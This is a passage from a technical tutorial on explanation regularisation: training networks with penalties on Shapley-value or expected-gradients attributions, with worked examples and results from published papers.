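Chen and colleagues also proved that averaging is a legitimate way to use many baselines. Let $B$ be a set of baselines, and let the value of a group $S$ be the average output when the features outside $S$ come from a random member of $B$. The Shapley values of this game are the averages of the single-baseline values:

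$$\phi_i(x)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x'\in B}\phi_i(x;x').$$

This follows from linearity, since averaging several games also averages the shares. In the two-feature network from the first section, the attributions at $(1,1)$ are 0.45 and 0.55 with the baseline $(0,0)$, and 0 and 0.6 with the baseline $(1,0)$. Averaging over both baselines gives 0.225 and 0.575. These add up to 0.8, the difference between the output at $(1,1)$, which is 1, and the average baseline output, which is 0.2.

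Chen and colleagues used two sets of baselines to explain a network's prediction of whether a 67-year-old man would die within 15 years. His age and sex accounted for most of his high predicted risk when the baselines came from the general population, but neither mattered much when the baselines were men over 60. A doctor may find the comparison with men over 60 more useful, but it would be a poor choice for a penalty on the use of sex, because every baseline would share the patient's sex and the attribution of sex would always be zero. The baselines for a penalty should differ from the input in the features the penalty is meant to control.

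Ying and colleagues compared five ways of replacing an object, using a simple attribution method that removes one object at a time. With only the penalty on low cosine similarity to human scores, accuracy on the development set (data held out for choosing settings) was 68.41% when zeros replaced the object's features, 68.29% with −1s and 68.80% with added random noise. Replacing the object with one drawn at random from the same batch gave 67.54%, and shuffling the feature values gave 43.10%. When they also trained the network to answer from the important objects alone, −1s did best, at 70.67%, against 68.55% for zeros. Part of this difference may be unrelated to attributions, because the replacement values also appeared in the extra training inputs.

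### Differentiable Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are also the solution to a regression problem. The regression looks for numbers $e_1,\dots,e_d$ such that, for every group $S$, the sum of its members' numbers is close to the group's value $v(S)$. It minimises

$$\sum_{S}\pi(S)\Big(v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}e_i\Big)^2,\qquad \pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)} .$$

The weight $\pi(S)$ is largest for very small and very large groups. It is infinite for the group of all features, which forces the attributions to add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, as completeness requires.

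Kernel SHAP fits this regression to a sample of groups. Each sampled group becomes a row of zeros and ones, called a mask, in a matrix $\mathbf S$. A 1 means that the feature keeps its actual value, and a 0 means that it takes its baseline value. The network runs on each hybrid input, and $Y$ lists the resulting outputs minus $f(x')$. With the weights $\pi$ on the diagonal of a matrix $W$, the standard solution for weighted least squares is

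$$e=(\mathbf S^{\top}W\mathbf S)^{-1}\mathbf S^{\top}W\,Y .$$

Ying and colleagues impose completeness by adding a row of ones with a very large weight. An alternative is to draw masks with probability proportional to $\pi$ and give all the sampled rows equal weight.

The formula is easy to differentiate because the network's parameters affect only $Y$. Once the masks are drawn, the matrix in front of $Y$ is a constant, so

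$$\frac{\partial e}{\partial\theta}=(\mathbf S^{\top}W\mathbf S)^{-1}\mathbf S^{\top}W\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial\theta}.$$

Ordinary backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing how a loss depends on the parameters, supplies $\partial Y/\partial\theta$.

In the two-feature network, the masks $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ give $Y=(0.4,\,0.5,\,1)$. As the weight of the last row grows, the solution approaches

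$$e_1=\tfrac12\big[f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(1,1)-f(0,0)\big]=0.45,$$

and $e_2=0.55$, the exact Shapley values.

This expression also shows why Ying and colleagues stop some of the gradients. Suppose feature 1 is spurious and the penalty is $e_1^2$. Training can reduce $e_1$ by lowering $f(1,0)$ or raising $f(0,1)$, which makes the network less reliant on feature 1. It can also lower $f(1,1)$ or raise $f(0,0)$, but these changes would worsen the predictions on the two training examples, $(1,1)$ with label 1 and $(0,0)$ with label 0.

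Ying and colleagues therefore treat the outputs on the full input and on the baseline as constants when they differentiate the attributions. The task loss then mainly determines the output on the full input. In the example, the penalty acts only on the hybrid inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The total $e_1+e_2$ is fixed, so the penalty can only move credit from one feature to the other. If outputs must lie between 0 and 1 and the predictions stay correct, $e_1$ reaches zero only when $f(1,0)=0$ and $f(0,1)=1$, so the network outputs feature 2. In practice, the penalty can still change the output on the full input, because the same parameters produce all the outputs.

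The regression has a unique solution only if it has at least as many rows as features. To save computation, Ying and colleagues attribute only $k$ of the $d$ features of each example at a step. They keep the other $d-k$ features at their baseline values in every mask and delete those columns from $\mathbf S$, so $k$ masks are enough. Training passes over the data many times, so the penalty still applies to many features.

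This shortcut changes the quantity that the regression estimates. The $k$ features get their Shapley values in a smaller game where the other features are always absent. With $k=1$, feature 1 of the two-feature network gets $f(1,0)-f(0,0)=0.4$ instead of 0.45. In the saturated network of Shrikumar and colleagues, where either input can produce the full output alone, each input gets 1 instead of one half. Averaging over more training steps does not remove this error. Another option is to draw a random order for adding the features and measure how much the output changes when feature $i$ is added. This takes only two outputs per feature, and the average change over many draws approaches the true Shapley value.

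One training step with Kernel SHAP looks like this for a single example:

```
K     = k features chosen from the d features
empty = stop_gradient(f(baseline))
S     = random masks over K, plus one row of ones
H     = one hybrid input per row of S, with features outside K at baseline
Y     = f(H) - empty
if K contains all d features:
    last entry of Y = stop_gradient(f(x)) - empty
W     = kernel weights, with a very large weight for the row of ones
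e     = solve(S^T W S, S^T W Y)
loss  = task_loss(f(x), y) + lambda * penalty(e, reference for K)
update the parameters using the gradient of loss
```

Here `f` returns the score for one class. Ying and colleagues use the score before the network converts it to a probability, because this is numerically more stable.

### Expected gradients

Expected gradients builds on integrated gradients, the method that Liu and Avci used. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of the way along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. By the fundamental theorem of calculus and the chain rule,

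$$f(x)-f(x')=\sum_i\,(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The term for feature $i$ is its attribution, so completeness holds. A computer approximates the integral with gradients at usually 20 to 300 points on the line. Using many baselines multiplies the number of gradients needed.

Erion and colleagues average integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the training data $D$. They then write the integral over $\alpha$ as an average too:

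$$\text{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb E_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

This is expected gradients. To estimate it, the computer draws a training example as the baseline and a random number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, then evaluates the bracket. The attributions add up to the output on $x$ minus the average output over the baselines. (The version of the formula in the appendix of Ying and colleagues has $x'-x$ in place of $x-x'$, which reverses all the signs.)

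#### How it differs from the Shapley value

Integrated gradients corresponds to the Aumann-Shapley value, which extends the Shapley value to games with infinitely many tiny players. We can split each feature's change from baseline to input into many small steps and treat each step as a separate player. If the steps arrive in random order, about half of each feature's steps have arrived by the time half of all the steps have. The input therefore moves along a nearly straight line from the baseline to $x$. As the steps get smaller, the total credit for each feature's steps approaches that feature's integrated gradient.

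The ordinary Shapley value switches each feature in one jump, so it depends on hybrid inputs, whereas integrated gradients depends on gradients along the line. Chen and colleagues call the two fundamentally different, and a penalty on one may have no effect on the other. Take the network

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_2+x_1(x_1-x_2)^2 .$$

Its output is 0 at $(0,0)$ and 1 at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. At $(1,1)$ with the baseline $(0,0)$, both Shapley values are one half. Integrated gradients instead gives 0 to feature 1 and 1 to feature 2, because the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is zero whenever $x_1=x_2$. If feature 1 is spurious and the only training examples are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, a penalty on Kernel SHAP would change this network, but a penalty on expected gradients would not. More varied training data helps, because lines between other pairs of examples pass through regions where feature 1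 has an effect.

#### Why one sample can be enough

Erion and colleagues usually draw very few baselines per example during training. With one baseline, the penalty adds one more gradient calculation to each step. They also avoid reading extra data by shifting the batch, so that each example uses another example in the batch as its baseline.

A single draw gives a noisy attribution. On a synthetic dataset, Erion and colleagues needed 100 to 200 draws before the attributions settled. But training takes many small steps, so the noise partly averages out across them, as does the noise from computing the task loss on small batches. Even one draw per example adds up to tens of thousands of draws in one pass through the data. Erion and colleagues used one draw for images, ten for predicting responses to cancer drugs, and 100 for a mortality dataset with only 100 training examples.

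The argument needs a qualification when the penalty is squared. If $\hat\phi_i$ is a noisy estimate with the correct average $\phi_i$, then

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat\phi_i-t_i)^2\big]=(\phi_i-t_i)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i),$$

so training also penalises the variance of the estimate. For $f=x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with the baseline $(0,0)$, a single draw for feature 1 equals $\alpha$. The true attribution is ½, so with a target of 0 the exact penalty is ¼, but the average one-draw penalty is ⅓. This does little harm when the target is 0, because a network that ignores the feature has neither an attribution nor any variance. With other targets, the variance can pull the network away from the reference. Multiplying the errors of two independent draws, instead of squaring one error, removes the extra term at the cost of a second gradient calculation.

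#### Second derivatives

The attribution contains a derivative of the output with respect to the input. Training on it requires differentiating again with respect to the parameters, which produces terms of the form $\partial^2 f/\partial\theta\,\partial x_i$. For example, if $f=wx$, the input gradient is $w$ and its derivative with respect to $w$ is 1, so the penalty can change $w$. Common deep-learning software can compute these second derivatives if it keeps a record of how it calculated the input gradient.

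Networks with ReLU units lose some of the training signal here. Take $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b)$ with input 1, baseline −1 and $b$ close to 0. The exact attribution is $1+b$, which increases with $b$. But a single draw gives either 0 or 2, depending on whether $\alpha$ falls before or after the point where the unit switches on. A tiny change in $b$ almost never changes this value, so the computed derivative with respect to $b$ is zero. Averaging more draws gives a more accurate attribution but doesn't recover the derivative. Smooth activation functions avoid the problem, as does Kernel SHAP, because training with it requires differentiating only the network's outputs.

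One training step with expected gradients looks like this:

```
baseline = batch shifted by one example
alpha    = one random number between 0 and 1 per example
z        = baseline + alpha * (x - baseline)
g        = gradient of f(z) with respect to z, recorded for differentiation
e        = (x - baseline) * g
loss     = task_loss(f(x), y) + lambda * penalty(e, reference)
update the parameters using the gradient of loss
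```

#### Speed in practice

Rieger and colleagues (2020) proposed a competing method that penalises the contributions of groups of features. They left expected gradients out of their skin-cancer experiment because they considered it too slow and memory-intensive. Erion and colleagues reran the experiment with the released code and found that expected gradients was faster and used less memory than the competing method when they trained the whole network. It needed about the same resources as the plain gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. The competing method had seemed faster because Rieger and colleagues had frozen most of the network and calculated part of the attributions in advance. Erion and colleagues, who were defending their own method, acknowledge that the competitor is probably more efficient when only a few groups of features need attributions and most of the network stays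 fixed.

### Comparing the estimators

Ying and colleagues compared several attribution methods as training targets on CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of questions about computer-generated scenes. They used only the cosine-similarity penalty and allowed each method the same total number of forward and backward passes beyond those needed for the task loss. In a separate test, they measured each method's faithfulness with the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores from the first section.

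| Method | Accuracy, at most 2 extra passes | Accuracy, 15 passes | Accuracy, 30 passes | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 71.07 | – | – | 1.19 | 20.46 |
| Plain gradient | 71.03 | – | – | 8.80 | 12.70 |
| Expected gradients | 71.80 | 71.75 | 71.54 | 5.15 | 12.39 |
| Remove one object | 71.11 | 70.99 | – | −5.01 | 14.34 |
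| Keep only one object | 71.04 | 71.16 | – | −5.17 | 22.43 |
| Kernel SHAP | 71.05 | 71.18 | 71.18 | 17.06 | 2.86 |
| Average effect | 71.05 | 71.03 | 71.15 | 17.35 | 2.83 |

An object's average effect is the mean change in output when that object appears and the others are present at random. The accuracies are percentages on the development set, and the faithfulness scores are in percentage points.

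Expected gradients gave the highest accuracy, but it led Kernel SHAP by only 0.36 to 0.75 percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals for test accuracy on this dataset were about ±0.6 points. Extra computation made little difference to any method. For Kernel SHAP, this suggests that noise was not the main obstacle, since 15 passes were enough to attribute all 15 objects in an image.

The ranking also depended on the rest of the loss. When Ying and colleagues combined all their penalties, the plain gradient did best, at 72.55%, ahead of expected gradients at 72.43%. Their version of expected gradients used a fixed baseline of −1s instead of the original's training examples, which made it closer to integrated gradients with randomly chosen points on the line.

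Kernel SHAP's poor faithfulness is harder to explain. Ying and colleagues used 1,000 samples per explanation to reduce noise, and trained the networks on images with random objects removed so that the hybrid inputs would resemble the training data. Still, removing the objects that Kernel SHAP ranked highest lowered the network's confidence by an average of only 2.86 points. Kernel SHAP also did badly on the other two datasets. Ying and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it.

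Some of the gap may come from the tests themselves, which remove or keep objects much as the two single-object methods do. But Shapley values also account for the effect of removing one object from the full image or adding one to an empty image, so such a large gap is suspicious and may reflect a problem with this implementation rather than with Shapley values in general. Anyone who trains on Kernel SHAP should first check on a few examples that the sampled values agree with exact ones.

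Erion and colleagues tested expected gradients on synthetic data with 60 features, using 18 scores that measure how the output changes as features are masked. Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of them, usually by a small margin (3.731 against 3.667 on the first score). Plain gradients scored 0.096 on that first score, close to random attributions. However, the labels were a linear function of the features. In a linear model the gradient is the same for every input, so it can't show whether a feature raised or lowered a particular output. The comparison did not include Kernel SHAP.

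### Networks that produce their own Shapley values

If a network computes its attributions in order to make a prediction, a penalty can act on them directly. Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, built such networks from small modules. Each module applies a neural network $g$ to only two to four features and computes their exact Shapley values. With two features and the baseline $(r_1,r_2)$, the attribution of the first is

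$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[g(x_1,x_2)-g(r_1,x_2)\big]+\tfrac12\big[g(x_1,r_2)-g(r_1,r_2)\big],$$

which takes four outputs.

The shallow version adds up the results of many modules. By linearity, the sums are the exact Shapley values of the whole network, but the network cannot represent an interaction among more features than one module takes as input. The deep version feeds the attributions from one layer into the next, so it can represent more complicated interactions. It still guarantees completeness and gives zero to absent features, but its attributions need not be the true Shapley values. On a small biological dataset, they differed from the exact values by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.0000002 for the shallow version.

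These networks need about four times as much computation as ordinary networks with a similar number of parameters. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the deep version reached 82.1% accuracy. A comparable convolutional network reached 80.0%, and the best networks of the time exceeded 99%.

Wang and colleagues also trained with two penalties on the attributions, one that discourages reliance on many features and one that discourages reliance on any single feature. On a breast-cancer dataset, the first penalty raised a measure of sparsity from 0.209 to 0.841 and left accuracy at 96.0%. They suggest that expert knowledge could supply other penalties, but they did not train towards a reference explanation.

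ViaSHAP, from Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, works with ordinary network designs. The network outputs one number $\phi_i(x)$ per feature, and the prediction is their sum. A second loss term trains these numbers to be Shapley values:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\beta\;\mathbb E_S\Big[\Big(f(x_S)-f(x')-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x)\Big)^2\Big],\qquad f(x)=\sum_i\phi_i(x).$$

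Here $f(x_S)$ is the network's own prediction when the features outside $S$ take their baseline values. The expression is the Kernel SHAP regression, but the network learns to predict the solution instead of solving a new regression for each input.

Alkhatib and colleagues prove that the network's attributions are exact Shapley values at the global minimum of the Shapley term, assuming that the term is zero there. This assumption is strong because the term is zero only if the value of every group is the sum of its members' attributions, which rules out interactions between features. In the two-feature network, feature 1 alone adds 0.4, feature 2 alone adds 0.5, and together they add 1, so no pair of attributions can match all three figures. The Shapley term therefore pushes the network towards fewer interactions as well as more accurate attributions. A weaker guarantee holds for imperfect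 training. If the error is at most $\varepsilon$ for every group, a feature with no influence gets an attribution no larger than $2\varepsilon$.

Across 25 tabular datasets, the best version of ViaSHAP ranked highest on average for predictive performance, though its lead over XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, was not significant. This version used Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. It also did significantly better than the same network without the Shapley term. Versions with conventional layers did worse than all the competing methods.

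The attributions were close to the true ones on most datasets. For the Kolmogorov-Arnold version, the average cosine similarity with fully converged Kernel SHAP values was above 0.9 on more than half of the datasets, but only 0.466 on one of them. By default, training used 32 sampled groups per example. A larger $\beta$ improved the attributions but slowed training, and an extremely large one prevented the network from learning properly. After training, an explanation requires no computation beyond the prediction.

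Fan, Yang and Ma (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability for Vision Models via Shapley Value Optimization*, apply a similar idea to large image models. They divide an image into 196 patches. One branch processes the whole image and gives each patch a contribution to each class, and these contributions add up to the class scores. The other branch runs the same network on the same image with some patches missing. The Shapley term penalises the difference between the score of the incomplete image and the sum of the contributions that the remaining patches had in the whole image.

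One of Fan and colleagues' networks is a vision transformer, which can process any number of patches, so they leave out the missing patches instead of filling them with stand-in values. They define the score of an empty image as zero. Their other network, ResNet-50, has a fixed input size, so they fill the missing patches with zeros.

Completeness holds by construction, but the accuracy of the individual attributions again depends on how well training reduces the Shapley term. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the transformer's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 76.8% and ResNet-50's from 75.3% to 76.3%. These gains may come from extra training rather than the Shapley term, because Fan and colleagues trained the networks further and then compared them with the original pretrained ones. Prediction took the same computation as before for the transformer and about 60% more for ResNet-50.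 Training also takes more computation than usual, because each step processes an incomplete image as well.

Neither Alkhatib and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues trained the attributions to match an outside reference. Such a penalty would add little computation, because the attributions are ordinary outputs and need no second derivatives. But the network could also satisfy it by changing the attributions without changing what it relies on. Suppose the two-feature network learns to output attributions of 0 and 1 at $(1,1)$ instead of 0.45 and 0.55, while its predictions on all four inputs stay the same. A penalty on feature 1's attribution falls to zero, although $f(1,0)$ is still 0.4. Only the Shapley term increases, as its average squared error on the two hybrid inputs rises from 0.0025 to 0.205, so the result depends on the size of $\beta$ relative to the penalty weight $\lambda$. The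 shallow networks of Wang and colleagues do not have this weakness, because a fixed formula calculates their attributions from the modules' outputs.

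## Writing the mismatch penalty and setting its weight

The mismatch penalty needs a formula for measuring how far the attributions disagree with the reference explanation, and a weight $\lambda$. The two-feature network illustrates both choices. Its attributions at $(1,1)$ are $\phi=(0.45,\,0.55)$. This time feature 2 is the spurious one, so the reference explanation is $t=(1,0)$.

### Penalties for different kinds of knowledge

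If people know only that certain features are irrelevant, the penalty can cover those features alone. With $I$ as the set of irrelevant features, the two usual versions are

$$\Omega_{\text{sq}}=\sum_{i\in I}\phi_i^2,\qquad \Omega_{\text{abs}}=\sum_{i\in I}|\phi_i| .$$

In the example, the squared penalty equals 0.3025 and the absolute penalty equals 0.55. The squared penalty pushes hardest on large attributions and hardly at all on small ones, so it can leave many features with a little credit each. The absolute penalty pushes equally hard on attributions of every size, so it is better at reducing small ones to zero. Ross and colleagues squared their gradients, while Ying and colleagues used absolute values.

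If the reference gives a number for every feature, the penalty can be the squared distance $\sum_i(\phi_i-t_i)^2$, which is $0.55^2+0.55^2=0.605$ here. This suits a reference on the same scale as the attributions, such as another model's Shapley values for the same output and baseline. Human importance scores rarely meet that condition, and for those Ying and colleagues preferred cosine similarity to absolute distance, squared distance and a measure from information theory. The penalty is

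$$\Omega_{\text{cos}}=1-\frac{\sum_i\phi_i t_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i\phi_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i t_i^2}} ,$$

or about 0.37 in the example. It has no value when the reference is all zeros, so examples in which people highlighted nothing need a different penalty or none.

Sometimes only the order of the features is reliable. In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained networks to answer questions about images, with image regions as features. Earlier researchers had asked people to answer such questions from blurred images and recorded which parts they sharpened. Selvaraju and colleagues turned these records, which covered 40,554 image-question pairs (about 6% of the dataset), into a human score between 0 and 1 for each region. The network's score for a region was the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features, summed over those features. They used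 the correct answer even when the network predicted another, because nobody had marked evidence for wrong answers.

Gradients have no upper limit, so the two sets of scores are not comparable in size. The HINT loss therefore looks for pairs of regions that the network ranks in the opposite order to people, and adds up the gaps:

$$\Omega_{\text{rank}}=\sum_{(i,j)\in M}|\phi_j-\phi_i| ,$$

where $M$ contains the pairs in which people rank $i$ above $j$ but $\phi_j>\phi_i$. In the two-feature example the loss is 0.10. It reaches zero when both attributions are 0.5, so the spurious feature can keep half of the credit. Requiring a minimum lead $m$ would reduce this problem, with $\max(0,\,m-(\phi_i-\phi_j))$ as the penalty for each pair. With $m=0.5$, the penalty in the example is 0.6 and reaches zero at 0.75 and 0.25.

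Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, tested another ranking penalty, which they took from *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* (2021). It compares each relevant word with the highest-scoring irrelevant word:

$$\Omega_{\text{order}}=\sum_{i\ \text{relevant}}\left(\min\Big(\frac{\phi_i}{\max_{j\ \text{irrelevant}}\phi_j}-1,\;0\Big)\right)^2 .$$

The example gives 0.033. This formula needs positive scores, which the 2021 paper gets by using each word's share of the total gradient in the sentence. Shapley values can be negative, and the formula can then penalise attributions that are in the right order. For example, attributions of 0.5 and −0.1 give a ratio of −5 and a penalty of 36.

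A sign penalty fits when people know only the direction of an effect. Let $s_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ should raise the output, −1 if it should lower it, and 0 if nobody knows. Then

$$\Omega_{\text{sign}}=\sum_i\max(0,\,-s_i\phi_i)$$

is positive only when a feature pushes the wrong way. For the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues described, a doctor could set $s_i=1$ for asthma. A model that lowered its estimate of risk because of asthma would incur the penalty, and a model that raised it by any amount would not. *Saliency Learning* (2019) applies the same idea to text, where annotated words should have positive gradients. It measures success as the percentage of annotated words that do.

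The table gives each penalty's value for the example, and its value if both attributions were half as large.

| Penalty | At (0.45, 0.55) | At (0.225, 0.275) | Zero when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant only, squared | 0.3025 | 0.0756 | $\phi_2=0$ |
| Irrelevant only, absolute | 0.55 | 0.275 | $\phi_2=0$ |
| Squared distance | 0.605 | 0.676 | $\phi=(1,0)$ |
| One minus cosine | 0.37 | 0.37 | $\phi_2=0$ and $\phi_1>0$ |
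| HINT ranking | 0.10 | 0.05 | $\phi_1\ge\phi_2$ |
| Sign, with $s=(1,0)$ | 0 | 0 | $\phi_1\ge0$ |

All of these add a term to the loss, whereas SHAP-Backprop uses the mismatch to reweight the task loss.

Few experiments compare the formulas directly. Joshi and colleagues tried six of them on language models, though with gradients, attention and learned scores instead of Shapley values. They trained sentiment classifiers on short film reviews and tested them on long ones. With attributions that multiply each input by its gradient, accuracy was 95.5% for the absolute difference, 90.0% for the squared difference and 84.5% for the ranking penalty, against 89.8% without a penalty. But with the same attributions, the ranking penalty did best at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

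Joshi and colleagues suggest that the absolute difference did well on reviews because it was neither too strict nor too lenient. The formulas don't support this very well, because the scores lie between 0 and 1, where a squared error is never larger than an absolute one, so the squared penalty is more lenient. Another of the six, the Huber loss, is exactly half the squared penalty for errors of this size, so switching between them only changes $\lambda$. Even so, the Huber loss scored 91.8% and the squared penalty 90.0%, and with learned scores the results were 88.7% and 82.5%. Each figure averages only three training runs, and the standard deviation for the ranking penalty on long reviews was about 10 points. A difference of a few points is therefore a weak reason to choose one formula over another, and the kind of knowledge in the reference is a better guide.

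### What the penalty changes in the network

In the two-feature network, the attribution of feature 2 at $(1,1)$ is

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\big[f(0,1)-f(0,0)+f(1,1)-f(1,0)\big]=0.55 .$$

Suppose $f(0,0)$ and $f(1,1)$ stay fixed, as they do when training stops the gradients on the baseline and the full input. The squared penalty on the irrelevant feature then has the derivatives

$$\frac{\partial\phi_2^2}{\partial f(0,1)}=\phi_2=0.55,\qquad \frac{\partial\phi_2^2}{\partial f(1,0)}=-\phi_2=-0.55 .$$

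A gradient step lowers $f(0,1)$ and raises $f(1,0)$ by equal amounts. With a step size of 0.1, $f(0,1)$ falls from 0.5 to 0.445, $f(1,0)$ rises from 0.4 to 0.455, and $\phi_2$ falls from 0.55 to 0.495. If outputs must lie between 0 and 1, repeated steps end with a network that outputs the value of feature 1. Without those limits, $f(0,1)$ approaches −0.05 and $f(1,0)$ approaches 0.95. Feature 2 then changes the output by −0.05 on its own and by +0.05 when feature 1 is present, and these two effects average to zero.

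By completeness, feature 1 gains the credit that feature 2 loses. In a larger network, the credit can move to any feature the penalty doesn't cover, including another spurious one that nobody has marked.

If $f(1,1)$ is free to change, the network can also reduce the penalty by lowering its output. Suppose it cannot learn to use feature 1 any better, so that $f(1,0)$ stays at 0.4 and $f(0,1)$ at 0.5. With squared error as the task loss on the input $(1,1)$, training minimises

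$$\big(f(1,1)-1\big)^2+\lambda\Big(\frac{f(1,1)+0.1}{2}\Big)^2 .$$

The best value of $f(1,1)$ is 0.97 for $\lambda=0.1$, 0.78 for $\lambda=1$ and 0.21 for $\lambda=10$. The penalty makes the correct prediction less confident without giving the network better evidence. Stopping the gradient on $f(1,1)$ removes this direct effect.

In the two-feature case, completeness also makes the target of 1 for feature 1 redundant. It gives $\phi_1-1=-\phi_2$, so the squared distance to the full target is always twice the penalty on feature 2 alone. With more features, a full target would also specify how the remaining credit should be divided.

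If the targets add up to the wrong total, the penalty leads to attributions that nobody intended. Let $\Delta=f(x)-f(x')$ be the total that the attributions of the $d$ features must reach. The attributions with the smallest squared distance from the target are then

$$\phi_i=t_i+\frac{\Delta-\sum_j t_j}{d},$$

because spreading the discrepancy equally makes the sum of squares as small as possible. Take a comment of 50 words with five highlights, a target of 1 for each highlighted word, a target of 0 for the rest, and $\Delta=1$. The discrepancy is −4, or −0.08 per word. The penalty therefore favours 0.92 for each highlighted word and −0.08 for each of the other 45, which means that every unmarked word should count against the label.

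Rescaling the targets to add up to $\Delta$ avoids this. Each highlighted word then has a target of 0.2, and the others stay at 0. Training should treat $\Delta$ as a constant in the rescaled target, so the network cannot reduce the penalty by changing the target.

### Scale and normalisation

The size of a penalty depends on scaling that has nothing to do with which features matter. If a network's scores double, its attributions double and a squared penalty quadruples. Averaging the errors over 5,000 words instead of summing them makes the penalty 5,000 times smaller. A value of $\lambda$ is therefore hard to interpret without the rest of the training setup.

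Dividing the attributions by their length removes their dependence on the scale of the network's scores. Ying and colleagues scaled each set of attributions to length 1 before applying the absolute penalty, because their attribution methods produced numbers of different sizes. In the example, this gives feature 2 an attribution of $0.55/0.711\approx0.77$, and halving all the original attributions doesn't change that value. The network can no longer reduce the penalty by becoming less confident.

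The disadvantage appears on inputs where all the attributions are close to zero. Attributions of 0.001 and 0.002 become 0.45 and 0.89, so a negligible effect can be penalised as heavily as a serious error. Dividing by such a small length also makes the gradients very large. Adding a small constant to the length before dividing limits both problems. Dividing every example's attributions by one typical size for the dataset instead preserves the difference between strong and weak effects.

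The reference needs to be on the same scale as the attributions. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained sentiment classifiers to match highlighted words. For attention weights, which add up to 1, they scaled the targets to add up to 1 as well. For attributions that multiply inputs by gradients, they scaled the attribution vector to length 1 but left the target for every highlighted word at 1. If four words are highlighted and have equal attributions, each attribution can be at most 0.5, so no network can match this target.

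In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, training on the penalty alone reduced it to 0.030 for attention but only to 0.349 for inputs times gradients. The mismatch in scale may partly explain this gap. They nevertheless settled on $\lambda=1$ for both, after trying 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4.

### Choosing the penalty weight

A weight copied from a publication may need converting, because papers apply $\lambda$ to different terms. Selvaraju and colleagues put $\lambda$ in front of the task loss and set it to 10, which is equivalent to a penalty weight of 0.1. Schwarzschild and colleagues gave the task loss a weight of $1-\lambda$, so their $\lambda=0.5$ weights both terms equally.

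Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda$ until the weighted penalty and the cross-entropy are about the same size. For example, if the cross-entropy is 0.7 and the unweighted penalty is 0.0007, $\lambda$ should be about 1000, the value they used in most of their experiments. In the test they reported, accuracy was highest when the two terms were similar in size at the start of training, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. With a much larger weight, the cross-entropy stopped mattering and the network did no better than guessing. They warn against the usual method of choosing the value with the best validation accuracy, because a validation set from the same source as the training data contains the same spurious features, so using them raises validation accuracy.

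This rule can give an enormous weight when applied to Shapley attributions from an untrained network. Such a network may give nearly the same output for every input, so all its attributions are close to zero. It is safer to measure the penalty after a short period of ordinary training. If the attributions come from a few random samples, their noise inflates a squared penalty, so it helps to average several estimates for this measurement.

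Equal losses also don't guarantee equal influence, because training follows gradients. The weights Ying and colleagues used show how large the difference can be. They used a weight of 1 for UpDn, which they trained from scratch. For LXMERT, a pretrained network, they used 0.001 for the penalty on irrelevant objects and 0.000001 for the cosine penalty. One minus the cosine lies between 0 and 2 whatever the size of the attributions, so their size cannot explain a weight a million times smaller through the value of the loss. The gradient of the cosine, however, grows as the attributions shrink. It is therefore worth comparing the gradients of the two terms with respect to the parameters, as well as the losses.

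The penalty weight chosen for LXMERT may be too small to change what the network relies on, because Ying and colleagues tuned it on data from the same distribution as the training set, which favours such small weights. At a weight of 0.000001, the penalty adds at most 0.000002 to the loss. Their search for LXMERT also stopped at 0.001, the value they chose for irrelevant objects, so a larger weight might have done better.

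Matching the terms gives a starting weight for a sweep. The useful range can cover many orders of magnitude, so the values should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 times the starting weight. Erion and colleagues searched from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-1}$ for their penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. They chose the weight that gave the lowest penalty among those that kept accuracy within 10% of the ordinary network's, and also reported results with a limit of 1%. They measured accuracy on the test images, which makes the final test less independent than if they had used a separate validation set.

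Fixing the limit on lost accuracy before the sweep prevents people from deciding afterwards that whatever they lost was acceptable. But the limit has to allow for the accuracy that the spurious feature provided. Ross and colleagues' network reached 98% on the training images of ordinary MNIST and 99.6% on Decoy MNIST, where the grey squares helped it. A network that learned to ignore the squares could therefore lose 1.6 points on decoy images, and a one-point limit would rule it out. If possible, it is better to apply the limit to a small validation set in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

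The sweep should also record the unweighted penalty on annotated examples outside the training set, because Ferreira and colleagues found that it can remain high unnoticed. With $\lambda=1$, their penalty on attention rollout, which combines attention weights across all layers, was 0.064 after training, twice the 0.032 reached by a network trained on the penalty alone. Agreement with the highlighted words had barely changed. When they increased $\lambda$ from 0 to 100, the penalty eventually approached its minimum, but the task loss rose.

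An alternative is to set a limit $b$ on the penalty and let training adjust the weight:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Omega(\theta)\le b .$$

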